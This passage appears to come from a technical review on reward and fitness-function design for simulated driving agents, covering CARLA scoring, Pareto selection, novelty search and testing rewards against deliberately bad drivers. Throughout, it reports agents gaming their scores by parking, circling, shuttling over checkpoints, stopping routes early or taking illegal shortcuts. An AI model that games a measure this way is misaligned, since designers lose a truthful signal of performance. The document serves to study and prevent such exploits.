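| Excludes the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by about five in one comparison and by more than three in the other, although the car drove no better. Zimmerlin and colleagues also point out that none of the leading entries on the official leaderboard completed more than 18.1 per cent of the route. They conclude that all these entries stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion alone is weak evidence of a strategy, because a car can also get stuck. But CARLA, which organises the leaderboard, confirms that participants had found it better to end a route early than to try to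 complete it, and says that this goes "against the spirit of the leaderboard". The participants knew the formula and wanted a high score, so this was adversarial Goodhart.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by the penalty per kilometre instead of the accumulated penalty. At a steady infraction rate, the penalty per kilometre stays the same however far the car drives, so the score rises in proportion to distance. CARLA chose a different formula when it introduced version 2.1 of the leaderboard in March 2025:

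infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of *c* × number of infractions)

The coefficient *c* is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that commits infractions at a steady rate now always gains by continuing to drive, as the last column of the invented example shows.

A car can still score higher by stopping before a dangerous part of the route. Suppose it has completed 90 per cent of a route without an infraction and has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at the last junction. If it stops, it scores 90. If it continues, it scores 100 without a collision or 50 with one, for an average of 75. A passenger might well agree with the decision to stop, even though the designer wants complete trips.

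The new formula also weakens the penalty for repeated collisions. Hitting a tenth pedestrian used to halve the remaining score, and now reduces it by only 9 per cent. Other consequences of a crash partly offset this. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that collisions often lead to timeouts or a blocked road, which also reduce the share of the route that a car completes.

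Version 2.1 also has rules against slow driving. A car that falls behind the speed of nearby traffic incurs a coefficient of up to 0.4 at each quarter of the route, and the program ends the route if the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.

### Paying only for progress

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained cars in CARLA by reinforcement learning with a reward that combines multiplication, crash termination and a very small penalty. At each time step, the car earns

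reward = (percentage of route completed in this step) × (product of soft penalty factors) − *T*

The soft factors lie between 0 and 1 and cover faults such as speeding, which a car may have to commit to avoid a crash. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trial and sets *T* to 1; otherwise *T* is 0. A complete route is worth 100 points, so no car can collect endless rewards by circling or waiting.

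Each soft factor reduces only the progress made while the fault lasts. It can't take away reward already earned, as the old CARLA score did, so avoiding further minor faults is no reason for a car to stop. Jaeger and colleagues kept *T* small so that the reward would not punish a beginner for starting to drive. A car that completes more than 1 per cent of the route before crashing still outscores a parked one, and on their test routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, that is only 10 to 20 metres. For the same reason, they require the factors to stay above zero for faults that a beginner can't avoid, such as uncomfortable driving.

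On a 1,000-metre route, the beginner from the worked example would earn 5 − 1 = 4 points and the reckless car 80 − 1 = 79. The safe driver would earn 70 if time ran out at 700 metres, and 100 if it had time to finish. The safe driver therefore outscores the reckless car only if the time limit is long enough, as with the ranking rule.

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier system that adds up separate rewards for the right speed, position and heading. A car standing at a red light earned the full speed reward, because zero was the right speed there. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

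Which reward worked better depended on how much driving data the learning algorithm used for each update. With 256 samples, cars trained on Roach's reward averaged a driving score of 34, and those trained on the simpler reward averaged 21. With 1,024 samples, the cars with the simpler reward scored 38 and the Roach cars scored 2. On many routes, the Roach cars had learned to stay still, since a stationary car could still earn high rewards for position and heading.

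The simpler reward produced a driver that scored 64 when trained on 30 times as much data. A hand-written driver scored 73 on the same routes, but it was given information about the hazards in advance. The effect of sample size may not apply to evolution, because evolution does not learn from individual time steps. The limit on *T* still applies, because selection also ranks a beginner that crashes below a parked car whenever the crash penalty exceeds what the beginner earned by driving.

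## Scoring several objectives separately

A designer who sets a penalty weight decides how many metres a crash is worth before seeing what the cars can do. Srinivas and Deb (1994) warn that combining several objectives into one weighted total gives a result that depends largely on the weights. Pareto selection needs no weights because it scores each car separately on each objective and never adds the scores together.

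### Dominance among four cars

One car dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The table applies this rule to four invented cars scored on two objectives, more distance and fewer crashes.

| Car | Distance | Crashes | Which car dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 m | 0 | Safe |
| Safe | 700 m | 0 | None |
| Fast | 1,000 m | 2 | None |
| Poor | 900 m | 3 | Fast |

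The fast car goes farther than the poor one and crashes less often. The safe car has the same number of crashes as the parked car and goes farther. Neither the safe car nor the fast car dominates the other, because the fast car goes 300 metres farther but crashes twice. These two cars form the Pareto front, the set of cars that no other car dominates.

When one agent crashes less but another scores better on the other objectives, a single total ranks one of them first, depending on the crash penalty. Pareto selection keeps both, so the designer can choose between them after the run.

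### One generation of NSGA-II

Dominance alone doesn't say which cars to copy when the front is larger than the population, or how to rank the cars behind it. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced a widely used answer called NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II). For a population of 100 cars, one generation works like this:

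1. The program chooses parents through small tournaments and produces 100 offspring from them.
2. It pools parents and offspring, which gives 200 cars.
3. It finds the cars that no other car dominates and calls them the first front. It sets them aside, finds the cars that none of the remaining cars dominates, and calls them the second front. It continues until every car belongs to a front.
4. It fills the next population with whole fronts, starting with the first, until the next front is too large to fit.
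5. From that front, it takes the cars with the largest crowding distance until it has 100 cars.

The tournaments follow the same order of priority. A car from a better front wins, and between cars from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins.

Crowding distance measures how far a car's results are from those of its neighbours on the front. For each objective, the program sorts the front by score and divides the gap between the scores of the cars just before and after the given car by the range of scores across the whole front. It then adds up these fractions. The cars at either end of the front get an infinite crowding distance.

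| Car | Distance | Crashes | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 700 m | 0 | Infinite |
| Brisk | 850 m | 1 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 1,000 m | 2 | 0.78 |
| Faster | 1,050 m | 4 | 1.15 |
| Reckless | 1,200 m | 8 | Infinite |

The fast car's neighbours are 200 metres apart, out of a range of 500, and 3 crashes apart, out of a range of 8. Its crowding distance is therefore 200/500 + 3/8, or about 0.78. If the next population has room for only four of these five cars, the fast car drops out, while the reckless car, with eight crashes, is certain of a place. Selecting by crowding distance keeps the population varied, but it favours cars with unusual results whether or not those results are good.

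### Parked cars and circling cars

In the worked example on crash penalties, the beginner that drove 50 metres and hit a wall ranked below a parked car unless the penalty was low. Pareto selection puts both on the front, so the population can keep learning to drive while still being selected for safety.

The parked car survives only until some car moves forward without crashing. A car that drives 30 metres and stops dominates it, and the safe driver later dominates them both. For a while, the front may contain both cars that brake before the first bend and cars that crash in it. Both kinds leave offspring, whereas a heavy crash penalty selects mainly for braking.

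Adding low energy use as a third objective keeps the parked car on the Pareto front permanently. No car that drives can match its zero energy use, so nothing can dominate it. It also sits at one end of the front, where NSGA-II gives it an infinite crowding distance. Adding any objective can remove a car from the front only if another car ties with it on all the old objectives. A designer can avoid the problem by scoring energy per metre instead and giving the worst possible value to cars that don't move.

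Scoring objectives separately does not fix a wrong measure either. If distance means path length, the circling car from the invented track scores 360 metres with no collisions, so it dominates the beginner, which covers 250 metres and hits a wall. The circling car stays on the front until another car drives more than 360 metres without a collision. If distance is instead measured as progress along the centre line, its score is −4 metres and even a parked car dominates it.

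Adding centre-line progress as a third objective would not be enough either, unless the designer also removed path length, the faulty measure. If path length stayed, the beginner would join the front because it makes more progress than the circling car, but the circling car would remain on the front too.

Pareto selection can at least limit how far a loophole spreads. Under truncation selection, copies of a car that exploited the fitness function filled the invented population of eight within three generations. NSGA-II discards most such copies when the front is too large, because their results are nearly the same and it favors cars in less crowded parts of the front. Cars that drive as intended survive alongside the remaining copies if they beat them on at least one objective, so a designer who repairs the fitness function still has some of them to start from.

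### Racing cars with several objectives

Agapitos, Togelius and colleagues (2008), in *Generating Diverse Opponents with Multiobjective Evolution*, used NSGA-II to evolve opponents for a racing game. They wanted cars with different driving styles, because players get bored with opponents that all drive the same way. Their simulator modelled the same kind of toy car as the Essex experiment. The track also held a second car, whose controller never changed. The evolving controllers were formulas built by genetic programming. Each run evolved a population of 500 controllers for 50 generations, and every controller drove five races of 700 time steps.

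The program calculated ten measures from these races, including progress, lead over the opponent, top speed, wall collisions, closeness to the other car, and how often the controller changed its steering or throttle command. Each run used two to four of these measures as objectives.

To get a cautious driver, the researchers rewarded cars for making progress and for avoiding wall collisions. "Much to our dismay", they write, the cars drove fast and crashed into the walls while turning. On the Pareto front, the cars that got farthest were those that hit walls most often. Both objectives were sound, but a car that crashes a lot stays on the front as long as no other car gets as far with fewer collisions.

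Evolved cars switch between commands much more often than people do, so the researchers then tried to make the driving more human by adding an objective that rewarded few changes of throttle command. On most of the resulting fronts, the cars with the fewest changes had the most collisions. The toy car has only forward power, no power and reverse, so it has to switch often to hold a moderate speed. When the researchers rewarded frequent changes instead, the front became more varied. One of the cars they tested followed a smooth path without touching a wall, though it was slow and did not get far.

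Another combination rewarded progress, speed, closeness to the opponent and a measure of steering changes. One of the resulting cars drew alongside its opponent on the first straight and pushed it away after about 32 time steps, usually leaving the opponent stuck against the wall. The attacker then continued round the track facing the wrong way. Its formula did not use the sensors that detect other cars. The attack worked because the opponent always drove straight ahead at that point, and it might have failed against a less predictable driver.

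Varied and aggressive cars are useful to a game designer. But Agapitos and colleagues did not also test a weighted sum of the same objectives, so their experiments cannot show whether it would have done worse.

An objective can also be useful during evolution even if the designer doesn't care about it in the final driver. In Agapitos, Togelius and Lucas (2007), *Multiobjective techniques for the use of state in genetic programming*, the cars lacked an important input but could partly make up for it by using internal memory. Rewarding memory use as a second objective made it easier to evolve cars that drove far. If the two scores had been combined in a weighted total, a car might have earned points by using its memory pointlessly. Keeping them separate lets the designer ignore the memory score when choosing the final driver.

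### Ranked objectives and imitated players

Designers who know which objective matters most may not need a front. Togelius, De Nardi and Lucas (2007), in *Towards automatic personalised content creation for racing games*, used a simpler method, which they call cascading elitism:

1. From 100 controllers, the program keeps the 50 that score best on the most important measure.
2. From those 50, it keeps the 30 that score best on the second measure.
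3. From those 30, it keeps the 20 that score best on the third measure.
4. It makes four copies of each of the 20 and mutates the copies, which restores the population to 100.

The researchers wanted controllers that drove like particular people, so that they could evolve racetracks to suit each player and test the tracks automatically. Track evolution would exploit any weakness in a controller, so their first requirement was that it not crash in unfamiliar situations. Controllers trained directly on recordings of human driving failed this requirement. They rarely completed a lap and could not recover from crashes because the recordings contained none.

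Togelius and colleagues therefore started from an evolved controller that already drove reliably on many tracks. They used cascading elitism to reduce three differences between it and the human driver, in this order: total progress, speed at each of 30 waypoints, and distance to the left or right of each waypoint.

After 50 generations, the controllers resembled the five players acceptably well. The players had completed between 1.31 and 2.59 laps in the time allowed, and the controllers reproduced these differences. The controller that imitated Togelius kept close to the wall in a long curve and crashed into it at the first sharp turn. The one that imitated the most careful player drove slowly along the middle of the track.

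The order in which the measures are applied can change which cars survive. Suppose 40 cars out of 100 are parked and 60 drive a short way and crash once. If the program first keeps the 50 best on distance and then the 20 best on crashes, no parked car survives. If it starts with crashes, the first step keeps all 40 parked cars and 10 of the others. The second step, on distance, keeps those 10 and 10 parked cars.

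The size of each group matters too. Togelius and colleagues point out that when two measures conflict completely, the second step keeps the members of the first group that score worst on the first measure. They chose the sizes by trial and error, much as other designers choose weights.

Van Hoorn, Togelius and colleagues (2009), in *Robust player imitation using multiobjective evolution*, took up the same problem in a modern racing game and proposed separate kinds of objectives for progress and for similarity to recorded human driving. Earlier imitation methods had either coped badly with new surroundings or failed to reproduce a player's style in detail. Rewarding similarity to a person would also penalize circling and other tricks that people don't use, although a trick that made more progress than any other solution would stay on the Pareto front.

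Separate objectives can help even when one number decides the winner. In *Multi-objective evolution for car setup optimization*, Muñoz, Gutierrez and Sanchis describe an adapted NSGA-II that won a 2010 contest in TORCS. It concentrated on lap time, but it tuned the car's settings rather than a controller.

### The corridor function in two parts

A direct comparison with single totals comes from Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They repeated Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment with a simulated robot in a looping maze. They compared three ways of scoring it, with 20 runs for each condition:

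- a product of speed, straightness and clearance from the walls, as in the original;
- two separate objectives, one for fast, straight movement and one for clearance;
- weighted sums of these two objectives, with five different weights.

Selection on two objectives used hypervolume instead of NSGA-II. Hypervolume is the size of the region of possible scores that a set of controllers dominates, so a controller is more valuable the more that region would shrink without it.

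Any weighted sum ranked at least one of the three useless robots invented earlier to test the corridor function (which parked, spun or pushed against a wall) above the clumsy driver. None of the three dominates the clumsy driver, though, because each scores zero on one measure. Pareto selection would therefore keep the clumsy driver, but it would also keep the three useless robots.

In the simulated maze, selecting on the product yielded the best combinations of high speed and high clearance more often than selecting on the separate objectives did. But all its best robots drove fast, then spun on the spot to avoid a wall, always turning in the same direction. Because the maze has both left and right bends, they got trapped in parts of it and visited less than 20 per cent of it.

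Results from the weighted sums depended heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.2 on movement, evolution got stuck on robots that only avoided the walls. With 0.6 or 0.8, it mainly produced robots that moved fast and did not avoid obstacles. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 worked better, but only a few robots across all the weighted runs explored the maze well.

The separate objectives produced all of these behaviours and also wall-following. Some robots kept a constant distance from the nearest wall, which slowed them down but took them round the maze. A much larger share of the robots from these runs explored well, so the advantage did not come only from having more robots to choose from.

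None of the scoring methods rewarded exploration, but Trianni and López-Ibáñez measured it afterwards, and a designer could use that measurement to pick a wall follower. The product selected efficiently for the wrong behaviour, while the separate objectives kept enough variety for the exploration measurement to be useful at the end. The experiment did not test whether separate objectives would still help if a designer rewarded progress round the maze from the start, which is possible in a simulator that tracks the robot's position.

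### Extra objectives as guides

Sometimes the designer can describe the desired behaviour but has no good measure of it. Trianni and López-Ibáñez suggest using several proxies as separate objectives in such cases. They tested this on ten robots that had to move as a flock. The two proxies were how far the group's centre travelled and how closely the robots stayed together.

With weighted sums, evolution often produced a tight flock that did not move. This still happened when motion had 80 per cent of the weight. With separate objectives, every run produced some flocks with reasonably good motion and cohesion. A tight, motionless flock could still score well on cohesion, but it no longer prevented moving flocks from surviving.

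Moshaiov and Ashram encouraged a single robot to drive in a loop in a maze by adding a separate objective for passing certain waypoints. This is similar to adding checkpoints to a racing score, and it needs the same precautions about order and walls.

Another of Trianni and López-Ibáñez's experiments had a clear measure of success but a bootstrap problem. Six robots had to switch off 18 lights, and each light went off only when enough robots were near it together. When two robots were enough, selecting on the number of lights switched off worked about as well as adding a second objective. When each light needed three robots, most single-objective runs stayed at or near zero. After the researchers added an objective for the number of lights each robot visited, every run produced satisfactory robots.

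The review *Beyond black-box optimization* separates goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, from process helpers, which only help the search find one. Visiting lights was a process helper, as was memory use in the 2007 racing experiment. A process helper does little harm if the designer drops it when choosing the final controller. If it stays in the final total, evolution can exploit it like any other proxy.

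### Novelty as an objective

A fitness function is deceptive if the steps towards good behaviour score worse than steps that lead nowhere. In a maze, for example, a robot rewarded for being close to the goal may enter a dead end next to the goal when the correct route starts by leading away from it. The function may rank finished solutions correctly and still guide evolution into the dead end. The invented loophole worth 40 points was deceptive because it blocked the route to good driving.

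Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed novelty search to avoid such traps by rewarding unusual behaviour in place of a score. As Huang explains, the program describes each behaviour by a list of numbers, such as the car's position at different times. It then compares that list with those of the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours:

novelty(*x*) = (sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours) / *k*

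Suppose five cars finish at 0, 2, 4, 70 and 250 metres along a track, and *k* is 2. The car at 2 metres has neighbours 2 metres away on both sides, so its novelty is 2. The car at 250 metres is 180 metres from one neighbour and 246 from the other, so its novelty is 213. It has the most offspring even if it crashed. Once many cars have finished near 250 metres, that position is no longer novel, and selection favours cars that finish elsewhere.

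In the maze runs that Huang reproduces from Lehman and Stanley, novelty search reached the goal of a hard maze and the search based on distance to the goal did not. However, novelty search does not specifically reward good driving, because a car that crashes in a new place is as novel as one that gets round a new bend. The designer also still has to decide which features of behaviour count towards novelty.

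Huang's comparison of fitness, novelty and hybrid search used groups of three simulated cars with identical controllers, which had to drive round a track with fixed obstacles, crossing vehicles and oncoming traffic. The fitness function averaged this score over the three cars:

(checkpoints passed / all checkpoints) × 0.9^(number of collisions)

Novelty depended on each car's speeds, sampled 100 times per trial. Huang had also tried the cars' locations and a combination of speed and spacing, but found no significant difference. The hybrid rescaled fitness and novelty to run from 0 to 1, then summed them with equal weight instead of using Pareto selection.

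Each method had 20 runs of NEAT, with 100 controllers and 100 generations per run. The table shows how many runs produced a controller that reached 80 per cent of the maximum fitness.

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Fitness | 9 of 20 |
| Novelty | 3 of 20 |
| Hybrid | 19 of 20 |

The hybrid's average best controller reached 80 per cent by generation 30, while the other methods approached that level only near generation 100. Tests on unfamiliar roads used nine new track layouts and groups of one, three or five cars. All three methods did poorly, with average scores of roughly 15 to 30 per cent. Overall, the fitness-based controllers did best and the hybrid ones came last, contrary to Huang's expectations. Novelty search did best only when a car drove alone.

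In the tests, a collision stopped the car, whereas in training it only reduced the score by a tenth. The stricter rule may have exposed cars that had learned to tolerate collisions, but it can't fully explain the hybrid controllers' poor results on other tracks, because they still did best on the training track under the same rule. Huang suggests that they had specialised too much in the training track. This fits the other evidence on single-track training, but the experiment did not train controllers on several tracks to test it.

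Novelty can also be scored as an objective separate from fitness. Trianni and López-Ibáñez cite an extensive comparison by Mouret and Doncieux in which multi-objective selection was the best way to encourage varied behaviour, though the comparison did not involve cars. In a driving experiment, the most novel way of crashing would always be on the Pareto front, so the designer would need to ignore novelty when choosing a driver from it.

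### When nearly every car is on the front

The more objectives there are, the less often one car dominates another. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for 100 cars whose scores are random and independent, with no ties. With two objectives, sort the cars by the first, best car first. The tenth car belongs to the front only if it beats the nine cars above it on the second objective, which has a probability of 1/10. The expected size of the front is therefore

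1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

The same reasoning extends to more objectives:

| Objectives | Expected cars on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

If Agapitos and colleagues had used all ten of their measures at once, and the measures had been independent, dominance would have eliminated almost no cars. Selection would then have depended mostly on crowding distance, which favours unusual cars. Real objectives often overlap, which makes the front smaller, or conflict, which makes it larger.

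A large front also keeps more cars that game the objectives. A car stays on a Pareto front if it has the best score on a single measure, whereas in a weighted total that score would have to make up for everything the car does badly. Each added objective therefore gives cars another way to stay on the front by gaming a measure. A designer should add an objective only if it measures something that matters in the final driver or if the search clearly needs it.

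Scoring objectives separately can waste effort when a good single measure exists. Trianni and López-Ibáñez acknowledge that single-objective evolution is more powerful in that case because it doesn't have to explore the whole Pareto front, though they expect this advantage to fade in longer runs. They also cite an experiment by Capi in which a robot had to guard another robot and collect objects. Pareto selection performed about as well as a series of weighted sums, and one run could replace several.

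### Choosing one car

A designer who needs one driver has to choose it from the Pareto front, which still requires weighing the objectives against each other. Choosing the safe car over the fast one means deciding that 300 extra metres are not worth two more crashes. This is the same decision as setting a penalty above 150 points per crash, except that the designer now knows which cars are available.

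The designer chooses only among controllers that no other dominates, and can see each one's trade-offs. Trianni and López-Ibáñez call the objection that this choice is arbitrary "a feeble argument". Researchers who use a single score also inspect and re-test several controllers before choosing one.

Their reply is convincing for a front with a few clearly different cars. With three or four objectives and hundreds of cars, a person can't watch them all, so the designer needs a rule. A racing designer could set a maximum crash rate and choose the car that goes farthest without exceeding it, as Mouret and colleagues set a minimum level of transferability. This works better at the end of a run than in the first generation, because by then some moving cars also stay under the limit, not just the parked one.

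The rule should use new trials, because the cars at the ends of the front may be there by luck. It can also include a measure that played no part in selection, such as exploration in the maze. Alternatively, the designer can examine part of the front during the run and direct the search towards the most promising region. Trianni and López-Ibáñez recommend more research on this interactive approach, which would let a designer notice a circling car and correct the distance measure before the run ends.

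## Testing and revising a fitness function

A fitness function can score hand-programmed cars as well as evolved ones, so designers can look for faults in it before they evolve anything. They can score a few deliberately bad drivers alongside a competent one and check that the competent one ranks first.

### Bad drivers as a test set

Seven hand-written drivers spend 60 seconds each on the invented 400-metre track:

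- The competent driver follows the middle of the road at 10 metres per second.
- The beginner hits the wall at the second bend, after 250 metres, and stays there.
- The parked car never moves.
- The circling car drives small circles near the start.
- The shuttling car reaches the first checkpoint after 8 seconds, then rolls back and forth over it, crossing it every 3 seconds.
- The reversing car backs round the track the wrong way at 5 metres per second.
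- The wall rider leans on the outer wall, which guides it through the bends.

Suppose a designer proposes giving an agent 10 points every time it passes a checkpoint and 1 point for each metre per second of average speed, and deducting 5 points for each new contact with a wall.

| Driver | Checkpoint passes | Average speed | Wall contacts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 7 | 10 m/s | 0 | 80 |
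| Beginner | 3 | 4 m/s | 1 | 29 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Circling | 0 | 6 m/s | 0 | 6 |
| Shuttling | 18 | 4 m/s | 0 | 184 |
| Reversing | 3 | 5 m/s | 0 | 35 |
| Wall rider | 8 | 13 m/s | 1 | 88 |

The shuttling car wins because the fitness function counts checkpoints in any order. The wall rider beats the competent driver because unbroken contact with the wall counts only once. The reversing car beats the beginner but loses to the competent driver, so a test without the beginner would have missed this fault in the function. The comparison with the beginner matters more in an early population, where no car drives competently yet.

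One fix is to multiply signed progress along the centre line by the fraction of the trial the car spends clear of the walls. Negative progress counts as zero. The speed term is then unnecessary, because progress in a fixed time already rewards speed.

| Driver | Progress | Time clear of walls | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 600 m | 100% | 600 |
| Beginner | 250 m | 42% | 104 |
| Shuttling | 76 m | 100% | 76 |
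| Wall rider | 680 m | 8% | 57 |
| Parked | 0 m | 100% | 0 |
| Circling | −4 m | 100% | 0 |
| Reversing | −300 m | 100% | 0 |

The new formula ranks all five bad drivers below the beginner. But a car that drives 110 metres and then stops in the road scores 110 and beats the beginner, which spends 35 seconds pressed against the wall. If the trial ends after 5 seconds without progress, the beginner loses only 5 seconds out of 30 and scores 208. The designer should add the stopping car to the set and rerun the whole set after every change, as programmers do with software tests.

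Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of check into a number for reinforcement learning. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the program counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order (*P*) and in the opposite order (*Q*). Without ties, the agreement is

(*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

which runs from −1 to 1. The designer of the invented race wants the competent driver above the other six and the beginner above the five bad drivers, which makes 11 pairs. The first formula gets 6 right and 5 wrong, an agreement of 0.09. The repaired one gets all 11 right.

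In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car, but a person would probably prefer the car to stay parked. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid-world task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent when they also saw the agreement figure. In the same task, 12 varied examples gave almost the same result as 1,200.

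However, a function with a high score can still have a serious fault. Twelve drivers make 66 pairs, and a function that misranks only one of them still scores 0.97. If it ranks a shuttling car above a competent driver, evolution may still produce the shuttling car. The designer therefore needs to check which pairs are misranked as well as how many.

### Drivers and roads nobody thought of

A hand-written test set contains only tricks the designer has imagined. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robot arms, also uses the candidate reward to score the successes and failures of an actual starting controller before any training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. For evolved cars, the designer could save drivers from a short trial run, label them by eye and add them to the set.

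The choice of test roads also affects which faults a designer finds. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method of searching for driving situations likely to expose faults in a reward function. In tests with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by how hard they looked. In one situation it found, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who tests only on difficult tracks could miss this fault.

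### Inspecting a run

The easiest check during a run is to draw the path of the best car in each generation. Togelius and Lucas printed paths like these for some of their Essex cars.

A run is worth replaying when the top score jumps suddenly. The car may be exploiting the fitness function, or it may have earned a large bonus for finishing its first lap. To find out, the designer can run the new car and its parent from the same starting position and compare each term of the fitness function. If the checkpoint count has tripled while the car's path has become shorter, the fault is probably in the checkpoints.

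The program should also save the whole population at regular intervals. If agents that exploit a loophole have already spread through the population, the designer can repair the fitness function and restart from the last population saved before the jump in fitness.

Disabling the sensors one at a time shows which ones a finished driver relies on. The designer replaces one sensor's readings with a constant, repeats the trials and records how much the score drops. If a car scores just as well without its wall sensors, it may have memorised the route. The same test can correct a misinterpretation of the car's behaviour, such as when a car seems to be ramming an opponent it can't detect.

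When a sensor is turned off by holding its reading constant, its average reading is a more neutral choice than zero. On the Essex cars, a wall reading of zero means that no wall is in range, so a constant zero amounts to false information. Two sensors may also duplicate each other, and the score then falls only when both are off.

### A measure that selection never saw

The strongest check compares the score with a measure of driving not used in selection, such as clean laps on tracks the population has never driven. In each generation, the program can subtract the whole population's average on this measure from the survivors' average. By the Price equation, this difference is the change in the measure due to selection.

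This gives an earlier warning than a plot of average skill. The average skill of the eight invented cars rose from 4.5 to 5.25 in the first generation after the loophole appeared. But the four cars that survived the next round of selection had an average skill of 4, so the difference was already −1.25 while the plot still showed an improvement.

The hidden test loses its value as the designer uses it to revise the fitness function. A designer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best hidden result is selecting on that result, even though the cars are never selected on it. Luck tends to inflate the best score among 20 versions, just as it does among 100 cars. If the hidden test uses only two tracks, the chosen version may also be one that happens to suit them. Repeating the test on the same tracks reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reveal this specialisation.

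Booth, Knox and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, as had the teams surveyed for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent to find food and water in a simple grid world. Of these experts, 68 per cent wrote reward functions that suited their chosen algorithm or settings but did worse than other reward functions under different ones, and 53 per cent wrote reward functions under which the highest-scoring behaviour was not the behaviour they wanted.

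The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. For example, a driving agent might earn 1 point per second for racing cleanly and 0.7 for standing still on a clear road, and lose 1 for touching a wall. Each rating looks reasonable by itself, but a car that races cleanly for four seconds out of five and touches a wall in the fifth averages 0.6 points per second, so it would score higher by standing still.

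The remedy is to keep at least one test for the end and use it once. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write reward functions, nearly does this. Its researchers tried 24 configurations of a new method on four robot tasks to tune it. They then compared it with earlier methods on 21 tasks and checked that the ranking still held without the seven tasks they had used at any stage of development.

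### Human preference as fitness

If no formula captures good driving, people can judge it directly. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, evolved reward functions for a simulated car in a residential neighbourhood with traffic and animals. The population consisted of reward functions instead of controllers, and each reward function trained its own car by reinforcement learning. Their loop works as follows:

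1. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the task and a list of the available measurements, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. Each reward function trains one car for 500,000 steps.
3. People watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better driver. They also tick boxes for what was good or bad, such as smooth steering.
4. The program converts the choices into ratings and keeps a new reward function only if its rating is at least the average of its group.
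5. GPT-4 receives highly rated reward functions with the raters' comments, and either changes one term or combines terms from two parents.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Every reward function starts at 1,500 points. If *A* meets *B*, the expected result for *A* is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

and *A*'s rating then changes by 32 × (result − *E*), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A car rated 1,500 that beats one rated 1,600 gains about 20 points, compared with 16 for beating an equal.

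The experiment ran for seven generations. In each generation, ten raters judged 20 pairs each, for a total of 1,400 judgements across the experiment. Training took about 50 hours per generation on 16 specialised processors.

Hazra and colleagues compared their method with Eureka, an earlier system that keeps only the best reward function of each round and discards the rest. They also ran both systems in an automatic version, with a hand-written formula in place of the raters. The remaining comparisons were a reward function designed by experts and a human driver. A new group of raters judged the best driver from each:

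| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve, human preferences | 1,575 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1,397 |

If these ratings are accurate, raters would prefer the REvolve car to the expert-designed one about 74 per cent of the time, and to the automatic REvolve car about 57 per cent of the time. The REvolve car also scored slightly higher than the automatic version on the hand-written formula (0.84 against 0.81), although only the automatic version used that formula for selection. Each method had only two runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

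A test in heavier traffic shows why a second measure is useful. Cars trained there with the best REvolve reward scored 0.68 on the formula, close to the human driver's 0.75. But their trials ended after an average of 135 of the 1,000 steps, while the human completed them all. A trial ends early if the car crashes or breaks the speed limits. The formula mostly measures speed and position on the road, and evidently gives little weight to how long the trial lasts.

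The winning reward function limits its total to between −1 and 1, so the penalties of 100 for a collision and 10 for driving too slowly both become −1. The speed term alone can reach 1.76, which exceeds the limit and can leave lane position and smooth steering with no influence. The cars drove well despite this, perhaps because a crash also ended the trial. The raters could not have seen these effects on video, but scoring a few hand-written drivers with the function would have revealed them.

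### Language models as designers and judges

Later systems use software for more of the judging. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a language model wrote ten reward functions per round, five of which were each used to train a racing agent. A second model compared the agents using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. The paper's limits on contact and off-course time were not used to choose the agents, so they served as a hidden check for exploits. The researchers had seen some agents take illegal shortcuts.

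| Method | Agents within the limits | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

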